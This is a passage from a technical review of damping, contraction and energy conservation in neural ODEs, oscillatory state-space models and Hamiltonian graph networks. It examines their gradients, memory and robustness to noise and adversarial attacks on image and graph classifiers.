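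In tests on several physical systems, the tolerated inputs ranged from 0.06 to 0.6 in normalised units. An earlier port-Hamiltonian network tolerated between 0.0005 and 0.03 on the systems where both were tested. For the double-well Duffing oscillator, the tolerance fell as the boundary approached the top of the barrier. The energy is flat there, and dissipation decreases with the square of the energy's slope, while exposure decreases only in proportion to the slope. The tolerance rose again once the region contained both wells.

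Another test used a drone model with 12 state variables, trained on half-second flights. Over five seconds, the certified model stayed inside its energy region, while an unconstrained model left it after about two seconds. The certificate covers the learned model, not the drone. Extending it to the drone requires proving a bound on the difference between the two, then reducing the dissipation by the most that difference could add to the energy before dividing.

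### Why confinement does not certify a label

In the classifiers discussed so far, the image determines only the starting state x(0), and no outside force u(t) acts afterwards. A tolerance for u(t) therefore does not directly give the change in x(0) that a classifier can tolerate. The original and perturbed states can also both remain inside the region and still receive different labels if a class boundary passes through it.

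The two guarantees coincide if the read-out assigns a whole energy region to one class. Suppose the Duffing oscillator classifies states by the well they occupy. A state at rest at q = 1 has zero energy. Every starting state within a distance of √2 − 1 (about 0.41) of it has less energy than the barrier and lies on the same side of it, so its class never changes, with or without friction. This holds even though the damped system has no finite Lipschitz constant that is valid for all times.

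This certificate for an undamped flow is independent of depth, but it requires constant weights and no outside input. Weights that vary with depth can add energy and carry a state over the barrier. The certificate also needs a safety margin if the numerical method conserves the energy only approximately.

The energy must also have separate wells. With tanh activation, the energies of the antisymmetric network and the general Hamiltonian network are sums of convex functions, so the states below any energy level form a single connected region. Zhao and colleagues use a potential built from sines in one of their graph networks to encourage many local minima. This kind of certificate would also require the read-out to assign the same class to every state within a well.

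## What damping costs in gradients and memory

Damping that shrinks perturbations also shrinks gradients, because the sensitivity matrix Φ propagates both. Galimberti and colleagues proved that the norm of Φ is at least 1 in undamped Hamiltonian networks, while Zakwan and colleagues proved that it is at most exp(−ρt/2) in contractive ones. The upper bound is below 1 for all positive ρ and t, so no network can satisfy both bounds over its full state. Zakwan and colleagues present their theorem as a guarantee against exploding gradients, but in a long flow it also guarantees that gradients vanish. If a flow has a proved Lipschitz constant of 0.01, at most 1% of the gradient at the final state reaches the encoder.

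Perturbations in most directions shrink more than the bound requires. In the antisymmetric network with an outer leak and n state variables, the Jacobian has trace −γn, so the geometric mean of the singular values of Φ(T, 0) is exactly exp(−γT). For the two-variable example with γ = 0.7 and T = 10, that mean is 0.0009, far below the upper bound of 0.135 on the largest singular value. The logarithmic norm in reversed time gives a lower bound of 0.000006 on the smallest.

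### Short flows lose little

The bound of Zakwan and colleagues depends only on the product of the rate ρ and the depth T.

| ρT | Largest share of the gradient that can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 5 | 8.2% |
| 10 | 0.67% |
| 20 | 0.0045% |

Zakwan and colleagues measured the loss in a 16-layer contractive network with two state variables, trained on "double circles", a set of points on two concentric circles. The norm of the sensitivity matrix stayed between 0.32 and 1 throughout training, and the network classified 99.12% of the test points correctly. The loss was mild, but the step size was only 0.000625, so T was 0.01. With such a small T and ε = 10⁻⁹, the theorem required practically no loss. The trained layers contracted far faster than the theorem required, since a flow needs a contraction rate of about 113 to reduce every perturbation to 32% of its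 size within 0.01 time units. In the table, the network belongs near ρT = 2.3.

Damping need not stop training, even when it shrinks gradients a lot. In the uniformly damped linear flow x′ = A(t)x − γx with antisymmetric A(t), the gradient for the weights A(t) is the product of the state at time t, which has shrunk by exp(−γt), and the gradient with respect to that state, which has shrunk by exp(−γ(T − t)). The product contains the factor exp(−γT) at every depth, so early and late weights train at the same pace. Larger read-out weights can cancel this factor, as they do in the certified radius. This fails for biases because their gradients do not contain the state, so the earliest biases receive only exp(−γT) times as much gradient as the last ones. It also fails when some directions decay faster than others.

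A designer can instead fix the total damping and spread it over the layers. Miglior, Gravina and Bacciu (2026), in *Stable Transformers for Graph Generation*, do this with the Cayley transform introduced earlier. Each of their L layers transforms an antisymmetric matrix minus γI, with γ = γ₀/L. If γ is below 2, the singular values of a layer lie between

a = (1 − γ/2) / (1 + γ/2)

and 1, so those of the whole stack lie between a^L and 1. As L grows, a^L approaches exp(−γ₀). With γ₀ = 1, about 37% of the gradient survives in the worst direction, whether the network has 32 layers or 1,000. The proof treats the attention scores as constants and leaves out the feed-forward blocks. The price of this arrangement is that additional layers bring no additional contraction.

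### Oscillators with fixed forgetting

Another compromise is to damp some directions strongly and others hardly at all. Sequence models are useful for studying this because the decay rate determines how long the network remembers an input. A state-space model updates its hidden state by a linear rule, so a computer can process a sequence of N items in about log N successive stages instead of N.

Rusch and Rus built such a model from oscillators in *Oscillatory State-Space Models* (2024). Their model, LinOSS, follows

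x″ = −Ax + Bu(t), with output y = Cx

where u is the input sequence and A is a diagonal matrix without negative entries. Each state variable is an independent oscillator with frequency √A. The matrices do not change over time, so this is one of the cases in which eigenvalues do determine long-run growth and decay.

LinOSS comes in two versions, which differ only in how they discretise this equation. LinOSS-IMEX uses semi-implicit Euler, so the oscillation never decays as long as c = Δt√A is below 2, where Δt is the step size. LinOSS-IM uses implicit Euler, which multiplies the amplitude by 1/√(1 + c²) at every step.

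The same c also determines how far the oscillation turns per step, namely by the angle arctan c. With c = 0.1, a full turn takes 63 steps and leaves 73% of the amplitude. With c = 1, it takes 8 steps and leaves 6%. A slow oscillator in LinOSS-IM therefore always remembers for a long time, and a fast one always forgets quickly. Boyer, Rusch and Rus (2025), in *Learning to Dissipate Energy in Oscillatory State-Space Models*, describe this as a rigid coupling of frequency and damping. (They print the eigenvalue formulas of the two versions with the labels exchanged.)

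### Learned damping in D-LinOSS

Boyer and colleagues remove the coupling by adding a trainable friction matrix G, also diagonal. Their model, D-LinOSS, takes the steps

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + Δt(−Axₖ − Gzₖ₊₁ + Buₖ₊₁)

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt zₖ₊₁

where z is the velocity. Although zₖ₊₁ appears on both sides of the first line, solving for it only takes a division by 1 + ΔtG. As long as (G − ΔtA)² ≤ 4A, which the model enforces during training, each step multiplies the amplitude by

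1/√(1 + ΔtG)

This factor does not depend on A, so the network can learn frequency and memory separately. At any frequency the condition allows, an oscillator loses half its amplitude in 1,000 steps if ΔtG = 0.0014 and in 10 steps if ΔtG = 0.15.

The undamped model can already approximate any continuous operator that computes each output from past inputs, so friction adds no capacity in principle, but it makes some functions much easier to learn. Boyer and colleagues trained all three models to imitate a system that multiplies its state by 0.8 at every step. D-LinOSS had an error of 0.00008, compared with 0.00245 for LinOSS-IMEX and 0.00080 for LinOSS-IM, the two older versions, which cannot have 0.8 as an eigenvalue.

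On real data the differences are smaller. In the table, higher accuracies and lower errors are better.

| Task | Steps in sequence | No decay (IMEX) | Fixed decay (IM) | Learned damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying worms by movement, accuracy | 17,984 | 80.0% | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| Classifying imagined movements, accuracy | 3,000 | 57.9% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Average accuracy on six such tasks | 405 to 17,984 | 65.0% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
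| Heart rate from sensors, squared error | up to 50,000 | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.062 |
| Weather one month ahead, absolute error | 1,440 | 0.508 | 0.528 | 0.486 |

Most of the gain in classification comes from having any decay at all. On the worm data, which has the longest sequences of the six datasets, the LinOSS version with fixed decay beats the one without decay by 15 points, and learned damping does slightly worse than fixed decay. On the weather task, fixed decay does worse than no decay. D-LinOSS reduces the error of the better LinOSS version by about 4% on both the heart-rate and the weather task. Its lead of 1.1 points on imagined movements is smaller than the variation between training runs. Its practical benefit is that users don't have to choose between the two versions in advance, which halves the number of settings to search.

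### Why long memory can be poor memory

An undamped network does worse on the longest sequences, even though it loses nothing. Its state only rotates, so it keeps every past input at full strength, including the irrelevant ones. If the inputs are independent and of equal size, each accounts for 1/N of the state's variance after N steps, or 0.01% after 10,000. With a decay factor of 0.99 per step, the latest input always accounts for about 2%, and one from 100 steps earlier for 0.27%. Having several frequencies helps a linear read-out tell inputs apart, but the read-out can't recover more independent inputs than the state has variables.

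*An Input-Dependent Readout Phase for Resonant Sequence Models* (2026) reports that in character-level language models with a linear read-out of a small state, removing the damping destroyed readable information instead of extending the memory. An ordinary character was lost within a few steps at any level of damping. The models had only six million parameters, and larger states may hold more.

Damping that depends on the input is more flexible, because the network can hold its state through irrelevant stretches and clear it when something important arrives. D-LinOSS cannot do this, since its friction is the same at every step. Boyer and colleagues name selective copying, in which a model has to reproduce only the marked items of a sequence, as a task beyond such models. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), on diagnosing machines from their vibrations, uses the update

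qₜ = αₜ exp(−iθ) qₜ₋₁ + (1 − αₜ) × (new input)

where the input determines αₜ, a number between 0 and 1. When αₜ is close to 1, the state hardly decays and also takes in hardly anything new, so it can't fill up with old inputs as an undamped oscillator does. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) derives a related form for Mamba-3, a recent state-space model. Between one input and the next, its state behaves like a damped oscillator whose friction and frequency can both change with each new item.

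Nonlinear oscillators also need damping to keep perturbations and gradients from growing exponentially. *Between Amnesia and Chaos* (2026) measures the largest Lyapunov exponent of a trainable network of oscillators with saturating springs at eleven levels of damping. The exponent falls from 0.23 at γ = 0.005 to −0.028 at γ = 0.6, crossing zero at about γ = 0.121. At the weakest damping, a perturbation grows by a factor of e roughly every four time units, and gradients grow with it. At the strongest, a perturbation takes about 36 time units to shrink by the same factor. For this network, some damping therefore makes long sequences easier to train on, and moderately exceeding the zero-crossing level shrinks gradients only slowly.

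A little damping also does not reduce the range of learnable functions. *Oscillators Are All You Need* (2026) proves that a model built from linear oscillators can still reach any desired accuracy over a fixed time span, provided the damping is below a positive threshold. This threshold depends on the desired accuracy and generally falls as the time span grows.

### Antisymmetric graph networks

Graph networks have the memory problem across space. They keep a state for each node, such as an atom in a molecule, and every layer updates that state from those of the neighbouring nodes. Information travels one edge per layer, so it takes 50 layers to reach a node 50 edges away.

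Gravina, Bacciu and Gallicchio (2022), in *Anti-Symmetric DGN*, applied the antisymmetric design to this problem. The state of node u follows

xᵤ′ = σ((W − Wᵀ)xᵤ + mᵤ + b)

where the message mᵤ is, in the simpler version, the sum of Vxⱼ over all neighbours j. The layers use forward Euler with a small leak −γI inside the activation, as in the antisymmetric recurrent network.

The proof of imaginary eigenvalues covers only the effect of a node's state on itself, and the graph as a whole can have real eigenvalues. If each node has one variable, W − Wᵀ is zero, so two connected nodes follow x₁′ = tanh(vx₂) and x₂′ = tanh(vx₁). At the origin the eigenvalues are v and −v, so some perturbations grow exponentially and others decay. The evidence for long-range memory is therefore mainly experimental.

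The evidence for antisymmetric networks is good on tasks that depend on distant nodes. On random graphs with 25 to 35 nodes, Gravina and colleagues used one to predict the length of the shortest path from one node to every other, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, compared with 0.07 for the best of seven earlier networks. The advantage nearly disappeared on five standard node-classification datasets, where nearby nodes hold most of the information. On PubMed, a citation network, the antisymmetric version scored 76.8% and the plain graph convolution 76.7%. The antisymmetric network kept its accuracy as layers were added, while four common designs lost between 24.5% and 78.2% of theirs on a co-authorship graph.

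### Port-Hamiltonian graph networks

*Port-Hamiltonian Architectural Bias for Long-Range Propagation in Deep Graph Networks* (Heilig, Gravina and colleagues, 2024) defines one energy for the whole graph by applying G to each component of Wxᵤ + mᵤ + b and summing over all components and nodes. The full state then follows a Hamiltonian flow, so the lower bound of 1 applies to its sensitivity matrix.

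Heilig and colleagues state the bound for each node's sensitivity to its own earlier state. The bound holds if the other nodes' trajectories are fixed, but it can fail when those nodes respond to the change. Take two connected nodes with W = I, V = ½I, no bias and tanh activation. Close to the origin, the sum of their states rotates at speed 2.25 and the difference at 0.25. After π/2 time units they are half a turn apart, so each node's state depends entirely on the other's starting state. The information is still in the graph, and the network is meant to move it between nodes.

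Their second theoretical argument is weaker because it relies on an upper bound on the influence of one node on another. This bound is much larger than the corresponding bound for ordinary graph networks, but a large upper bound doesn't show that the influence is strong.

Heilig and colleagues add a trainable friction term on the momentum and a trainable external force, which let the network depart from conservation. The table compares their networks on two distance tasks and two tasks on peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. A node's eccentricity is its distance from the farthest node. The distance columns give the base-10 logarithm of the squared error, so a value lower by 1 means the squared error is ten times smaller.

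| Network | Eccentricity | Shortest paths | Peptide function, precision (higher is better) | Peptide structure, error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain graph convolution | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.593 | 0.3496 |
| Antisymmetric | 0.30 | −3.40 | 0.598 | 0.2874 |
| Hamiltonian, conserving | −0.72 | −3.05 | 0.696 | 0.2581 |
| Hamiltonian with friction and force | −0.93 | −4.30 | 0.701 | 0.2465 |

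Departing from energy conservation reduces the shortest-path error about 18-fold, but the gain in predicting peptide function is within the variation between runs. Friction may not be the cause of these improvements, because the external force changes at the same time and some versions of the friction term can become negative, which adds energy. Careful tuning also matters, since the plain graph convolution reaches 0.686 and 0.2460 on the peptide tasks with better training settings and added information about node positions.

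Heilig and colleagues tested the effect of friction alone on Minesweeper, a task where the network has to find the mines on a grid. The conserving network scored 98.45% area under the ROC curve. Adding a constant, trainable friction barely changed the score, to 98.42%, but friction computed by a small neural network lowered it to 95.33%, and friction computed by a graph network lowered it to 93.42%. When the task was to carry a label unchanged across a graph, the conserving network did better over long distances on two of three graph shapes.

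They explain this by saying that Minesweeper involves counting and needs all the information, while shortest paths do not require constant energy. But they also say that shortest paths involve counting. A clearer difference is that a shortest-path algorithm replaces a provisional distance whenever it finds a shorter one, so discarding old values is part of the task. For peptides, they suggest that the added terms filter out noise, but they did not test this. They recommend choosing the terms separately for each dataset.

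### Depth favours conservation

Light damping is easiest to justify in deep networks whose nodes must stay distinguishable. Miglior and colleagues studied networks that generate graphs by starting with a random graph and gradually removing noise. Ordinary attention averages over nodes, so node states become more alike with every layer. Replacing it with an orthogonal matrix for each attention head prevents this averaging.

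With eight layers, the ordinary network was better at generating planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. Of its 40 samples, 95.5% were valid, new and distinct, compared with 90% for the orthogonal network. With 32 layers, the ordinary network produced no usable graphs, while the orthogonal one reached 100%. The two networks differ in more than damping, so Miglior and colleagues also varied γ₀ within the orthogonal network. Graph quality fell steadily as damping increased.

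The contractive Hamiltonian network is also less accurate on clean images. With twelve layers, it correctly classified 89.8% of handwritten digits, 5.5 percentage points less than its undamped counterpart.

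## Noise and attack experiments

The contractive Hamiltonian network is less accurate on clean images but far more accurate on noisy ones. Zakwan and colleagues showed this in 2022 on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They trained three kinds of network on clean images, then corrupted the 10,000 test images with either Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a given share of the pixels black or white. The table gives accuracies in percent, and those for noisy images are averages over ten corrupted copies of the test set.

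| Layers | Network | Clean | Gaussian, variance 0.05 | Gaussian, variance 0.2 | 5% of pixels | 20% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Residual | 97.0 | 63.0 | 52.6 | 59.8 | 42.0 |
| 4 | Undamped Hamiltonian | 94.6 | 31.1 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 23.8 |
| 4 | Contractive Hamiltonian | 92.4 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 79.9 | 63.8 |
| 8 | Residual | 97.3 | 33.0 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 28.1 |
| 8 | Undamped Hamiltonian | 95.2 | 60.8 | 49.9 | 61.2 | 45.6 |
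| 8 | Contractive Hamiltonian | 89.0 | 86.3 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 72.2 |
| 12 | Residual | 96.9 | 39.1 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 29.8 |
| 12 | Undamped Hamiltonian | 95.2 | 26.8 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 22.8 |
| 12 | Contractive Hamiltonian | 89.8 | 85.7 | 81.0 | 84.9 | 72.8 |

The two Hamiltonian networks differ only in the damping γ and a tiny quadratic energy term, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of damping. Under the weaker Gaussian noise, damping raises accuracy by 26 to 59 points. The undamped network has no consistent advantage over an ordinary residual network, since it is more accurate with eight layers but less accurate with four and twelve.

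Those reversals are probably due more to chance than to depth. Averaging over ten noisy copies evens out the randomness of the noise, but not that of training. The group's 2025 study trained each network ten times, and the accuracy of an ordinary neural ODE under mild Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 23 points across those runs. The contractive network's lead is less likely to be due to chance, because it holds at all three depths and under every kind of noise.

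The experiment shows that the damped layers tolerate noise better, but contraction may not be the reason. The layers use forward Euler, which can magnify rotating features and spoil contraction, as described earlier. With the step size used here, twelve undamped layers would magnify a feature that rotates at ω = 9 by a factor of 35. The paper gives no trained values of γ, so readers cannot check whether the damped layers overshoot. The experiment therefore does not test the theorem about the flow.

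Random noise is also a poor test of a worst-case guarantee. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise of variance 0.05 on a 784-pixel image has a typical length of 6.3, but it is spread over 784 independent directions, so its typical component along any one of them is only 0.22. An attacker can put the whole perturbation into the most damaging direction. Zakwan and colleagues left attacks to future work and computed no certified radii for MNIST. Their two-dimensional example, described earlier, does consider the worst direction, but it has only six training points.

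### Misleading gradients

A network that withstands one attack may still be fragile, because a better attack might succeed. This matters especially for neural ODEs, as Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found when they tested a network of their own design in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*.

SONet is built from blocks that follow Haber and Ruthotto's paired equations. The theory includes a small leak inside the activation, but the experiments set it to zero. Since the weights are also constant within each block, the block's exact flow conserves energy. A second network, SOBlock, is an ordinary residual network with one of these blocks in place of its first layer. The comparison network is a residual network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that uses attacked images as well as clean ones.

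The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, under attacks that may change each colour value by at most 0.031. The first two attacks repeatedly follow the gradient of the training loss. The third uses gradients of a different objective, and the last uses only the network's scores, without gradients.

| Network | Clean | Loss gradient, 20 steps | Loss gradient, 1,000 steps | Other objective | No gradients |
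|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.4 | 61.6 | 24.3 | 11.2 | 15.1 |
| SOBlock | 91.6 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 0 | 11.7 |
| Residual, adversarially trained | 76.3 | 45.2 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 66.0 |

The last two columns show that the conserving networks are less robust than the adversarially trained one, although they seem more robust under the 20-step attack and are more accurate on clean images. An attack without gradients has less information to work with, so it should normally do less damage than one that uses them. It does less damage to the adversarially trained network, but far more to SONet and SOBlock. The gradients of these two networks must therefore have pointed the 20-step attack in poor directions, an effect known as gradient masking or obfuscated gradients.

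Huang and colleagues trace the masking to the solver. SONet uses an adaptive solver, which computes each step with two formulas of different accuracy and shortens the step if the results differ too much. The step sizes depend on the image, so every small change an attacker makes also slightly alters the computation. When they trained a larger version of SOBlock with fixed steps instead, its accuracy under the loss-gradient attacks fell from 63–71% to zero. An ordinary neural ODE showed the same pattern, so the masking does not depend on the antisymmetric design.

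Two details weaken this explanation. Reducing the solver's error tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 should remove most of the distortion, yet the larger SOBlock still scored 46% after 1,000 attack steps. The fixed-step solvers also covered the interval from 0 to 1 in a single step. With forward Euler, this turns the block into an ordinary residual layer, so its score of zero is weak evidence about a conserving flow. The two attacks that broke the adaptive networks are better evidence because they succeeded against the original solver, and they show that SONet was not robust, whatever caused the masking.

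The paper also states a theorem that SONet's blocks are stable for every integration time. In the proof, the eigenvalues are taken to imply that the length of a state cannot grow. But it can grow in the smallest such block, x′ = −tanh z and z′ = tanh x. At x = 1 and z = 5, the state's distance from the origin grows at a rate of 0.55, and it still grows if a sufficiently small leak is added.

### Penalties that encourage contraction

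Zakwan and colleagues (2025) included attacks in their experiments and checked for gradient masking. They added a contraction penalty to the training loss of a standard neural ODE instead of building contraction into the equation. The most general version computes the Jacobian at every state the training images pass through and penalises the network wherever the contraction condition fails.

Even if this penalty falls to zero, it does not prove that the flow is contracting, because it checks only finitely many states. Consider the one-variable flow

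x′ = x − x³

with training points for two classes at x = −1 and x = 1. Both points are equilibria, so every sampled state lies at −1 or 1. The Jacobian 1 − 3x² is −2 there, which gives a penalty of zero for the rate used in the experiments. At x = 0, however, the Jacobian is 1. Two inputs at −0.001 and 0.001 separate exponentially and end up near different training points.

Zakwan and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty secures contraction only near the sampled trajectories. How near depends on how quickly the Jacobian changes, which has to be bounded. In the example, the Jacobian changes by at most 6 per unit of distance between 0 and 1, so it is guaranteed to stay negative within a third of a unit of the training point at 1. A trained network would need such a bound along every trajectory, and the certificate would cover only inputs close to the training images.

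The experiments used a penalty on the convolution filters, which takes less computation. It comes from the earlier condition that the weight matrix have a strongly negative diagonal. Because that condition covers all states, a penalty of exactly zero in every layer would prove that the flow contracts everywhere. But training only balances the penalty against the classification loss, and the paper does not report whether the penalty reached zero. With the activation slopes used (0.1 to 1) and ρ = 2, a zero penalty requires the central weight of the filter from each channel to itself to be −10 or lower, even if all other weights are zero.

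The networks had ten layers with h = 0.01. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over ten training runs. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, slightly weaker than in the earlier study, which used a variance of 0.05 (a standard deviation of about 0.22). The attacks change each pixel by at most 0.03.

| Images | Penalty | Clean | Gaussian noise, 0.2 | 20% of pixels | One-step attack | Repeated attack |
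|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 98 | 45 ± 21 | 54 ± 11 | 42 ± 9 | 36 ± 11 |
| MNIST | yes | 98 | 79 ± 8 | 68 ± 8 | 68 ± 4 | 66 ± 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 88 | 47 ± 4 | 51 ± 4 | 13 ± 1 | 11 ± 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 88 | 72 ± 2 | 57 ± 5 | 28 ± 2 | 26 ± 2 |

The penalty improves accuracy in all these tests and, unlike the damping in the 2022 networks, does not measurably reduce accuracy on clean images. But the networks are still not robust. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the network trained with the penalty still misclassifies three quarters of the attacked images.

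Gradient masking probably does not explain the improvement. The networks use fixed steps, and the activation slopes never fall below 0.1. The repeated attack does slightly more damage than the one-step attack, as expected when gradients are informative. Zakwan and colleagues also tested the network trained with the penalty on MNIST images made by attacking the ordinary network. It classified 89% of them correctly, compared with 65% when the same kind of attack used its own gradients, so those gradients were useful to the attacker. However, they did not try the two kinds of attack that exposed SONet's weakness.

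It is unclear whether contraction explains the improvement. With ρ = 2 and T = 0.1, a zero penalty guarantees only that the flow shrinks perturbations by about 10%. Over the tested range of ρ, from 0.1 to 15, the guaranteed shrinkage rises from 0.5% to 53%, yet average accuracy on MNIST hardly changed, with or without noise or attacks. This would be expected if uniform shrinkage reduces the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor. The penalty may instead help by suppressing the off-centre filter weights, which can mix and magnify features. A comparison with ordinary weight decay could have tested this, but the study compared the penalised networks only with unpenalised ones.

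### The case for energy conservation in graphs

Zhao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about which kind of stability helps. Their two-rate example showed that a flow with one attracting equilibrium can erase the difference between classes. They argue that an energy-conserving flow keeps node features apart. They also argue that the system as a whole should absorb a local disturbance, because an attack usually affects only part of a graph, while the energy depends on all of it.

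The experiments tested two networks, HANG and HANG-quad. HANG (Hamiltonian graph diffusion) gives each node a position and a momentum and learns an energy function made of two graph convolutions with a tanh between them. The final positions determine the nodes' classes. HANG-quad uses an energy that is quadratic in the momentum, plus a potential built from sines. Other models in the comparison included GRAND, which spreads features between neighbours like heat, and GraphCON, which treats nodes as coupled oscillators.

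In the main experiments, the attacker adds nodes to the graph after training and chooses their connections and features. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, the limits are 60 nodes and 20 edges. Pubmed is a larger citation network. Black-box attacks use a substitute network to prepare the changes, while white-box attacks use the target network. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the lowest result from three black-box and two white-box methods.

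| Network | Cora, clean | Cora, black-box | Cora, white-box | Pubmed, clean | Pubmed, black-box | Pubmed, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANG | 87.1 | 77.5 | 64.5 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 68.6 |
| HANG-quad | 79.7 | 78.3 | 77.4 | 88.1 | 87.4 | 87.6 |
| GraphCON | 86.3 | 42.3 | 19.0 | 88.8 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| GRAND | 87.5 | 39.4 | 14.7 | 88.4 | 44.4 | 36.2 |
| Plain graph convolution | 88.3 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 88.5 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

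HANG and HANG-quad resist these particular attacks much better than the other graph networks do, and the differences are far too large to be chance. On a network of computer-science co-authors, the plain graph convolution's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 3.6%, while both Hamiltonian networks stayed above 93% even under white-box attack.

### Does conservation explain the graph results?

The energy argument does not cover attacks that add nodes, because these change the equation, the energy function and the number of state variables. The original and attacked graphs each conserve their own energy, but this does not bound the difference between their node features.

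Conserving energy also does not keep HANG's states bounded, although Zhao and colleagues claim it does. They reason that the energy would become infinite if the states did, but the energy passes through a tanh, so it stays below a fixed value however large the features are.

Another possible explanation is the form of HANG's energy, which is the length of a vector with one entry per node. The energy's gradient contains that vector divided by its length, so the speed of the whole graph's state cannot exceed the product of the norms of the two convolutions, whatever features the attacker chooses. Injected nodes can therefore change the other nodes' features only by a limited amount in three layers. This limit would remain if the network had damping.

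The experiments also conserve energy only approximately, because they use three forward Euler steps of length 1. For a rotation at speed 1, each step doubles the energy. Zhao and colleagues tried other solvers on Citeseer, a third citation network. Under one black-box attack, HANG scored 72.3% with forward Euler, 70.6% with a symplectic method and 73.6% with an accurate adaptive solver. If exact conservation caused the robustness, the better solvers should have helped more consistently.

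GraphCON conserves an energy only with a linear activation, a constant coupling matrix and no damping. Its failure therefore does not show that conserving networks fail, although it is sometimes cited as an example. Attacks on the training graph are more informative. When an attack had altered 25% of the edges in a network of political blogs, HANG scored 65.8% and GRAND 67.7%, so the conserving design brought no advantage. HANG-quad scored 86.9%, which suggests that its particular energy matters more than conservation itself.

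Part of HANG-quad's resistance may come from relying less on neighbours. A network that ignored all edges would be immune to injected nodes but would lose accuracy where neighbours are informative. On Cora, HANG-quad loses at most 2.3 points under attack, but its clean accuracy is 7 to 9 points below that of the other networks. Larger attacks do break it, so it must use edges to some extent. The published comparisons don't include a baseline that uses only each node's own features or a version of HANG with added damping, either of which would show how much of the resistance comes from relying less on neighbours.

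### Attacks that fit the defence

The black-box results probably overstate the robustness of the Hamiltonian networks. The plain graph convolution has identical scores in the black-box and white-box tests, which suggests that it served as the substitute network. If so, the black-box attacks were designed for a graph convolution, which gave very different networks an advantage. With access to HANG itself, the same methods lowered its accuracy by a further 13 points on both Cora and Pubmed.

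White-box access barely lowered HANG-quad's scores, but the results show warning signs similar to SONet's. On Pubmed, its lowest score was slightly higher under white-box than under black-box attack, although the difference is within the variation between runs. The slope of a sine changes sign repeatedly, which could send a gradient-based attack in the wrong direction.

Larger black-box attacks give stronger evidence that the standard attacks missed weaknesses. The table shows HANG-quad's accuracy on Cora under one attack method as the attack's limits rise.

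| Limit on nodes / edges | 100 / 60 | 120 / 80 | 140 / 100 | 160 / 120 | 180 / 140 | 200 / 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.0% | 18.2% | 59.5% | 17.8% | 30.3% | 16.7% |

An attacker with higher limits can always repeat a smaller attack, so raising the limits cannot raise worst-case accuracy from 18.2% to 59.5%. The attack method failed to find the more damaging attack. HANG's accuracy fell more gradually and was still 68.4% at the highest limits.

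Zhao and colleagues also combined HANG with adversarial training, which raised its accuracy under a white-box attack on Pubmed from 68.6% to 88.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. The Hamiltonian design alone had therefore left a considerable weakness that ordinary adversarial training could remove.

*GPromptShield* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks, which exploit full knowledge of how a defence works, have shown existing graph defences to be less robust than their papers reported. Most of those defences look for some property that distinguishes attacked edges from real ones, so an attacker can evade them by leaving that property unchanged. HANG does not filter edges, but it should also be tested against adaptive attacks. Its white-box tests used general-purpose methods, whereas an adaptive attack would have to take account of its solver and the form of its energy.

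*Coupling Graph Neural Networks with Fractional Order Continuous Dynamics* (2024) improves graph flows in another way, by replacing the ordinary time derivative with a fractional one, which depends on the state's whole history. The resulting networks were more accurate than those with ordinary derivatives under both black-box and white-box injection attacks, and accuracy under attack fell as the order of the derivative increased. White-box attacks again did more damage than black-box ones.

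### One region of attraction per class

A model can keep damping without being limited to a single equilibrium. In *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) accept Zhao and colleagues' objection to a single equilibrium and use several attracting equilibria instead, one for each class. The earlier example similarly classified states by the energy well they occupied.

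Their network, Zubov-Net, learns a function Wᵢ for each class i. It is zero at that class's equilibrium, and the region where it is below 1 should be the set of states that the flow draws to the equilibrium. By a theorem of Zubov, this is the case if Wᵢ tends to 1 at the region's boundary and changes along every trajectory inside the region according to

Wᵢ′ = −Φ(1 − Wᵢ)

where Φ is a function that is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. The same functions serve as the classifier, so the class boundaries can follow the regions of attraction. During training, one loss penalises violations of Zubov's equation, another sends each example to the correct region, and a third keeps the regions apart.

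Luo, Zou and Huang report high clean accuracy and better resistance to noise and to white-box and black-box attacks on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also prove a certified margin for networks that minimise the three losses, but training can evaluate those losses only at a finite number of states. As with the sampled contraction penalty, certifying a trained network would require a bound that also covers the states in between.
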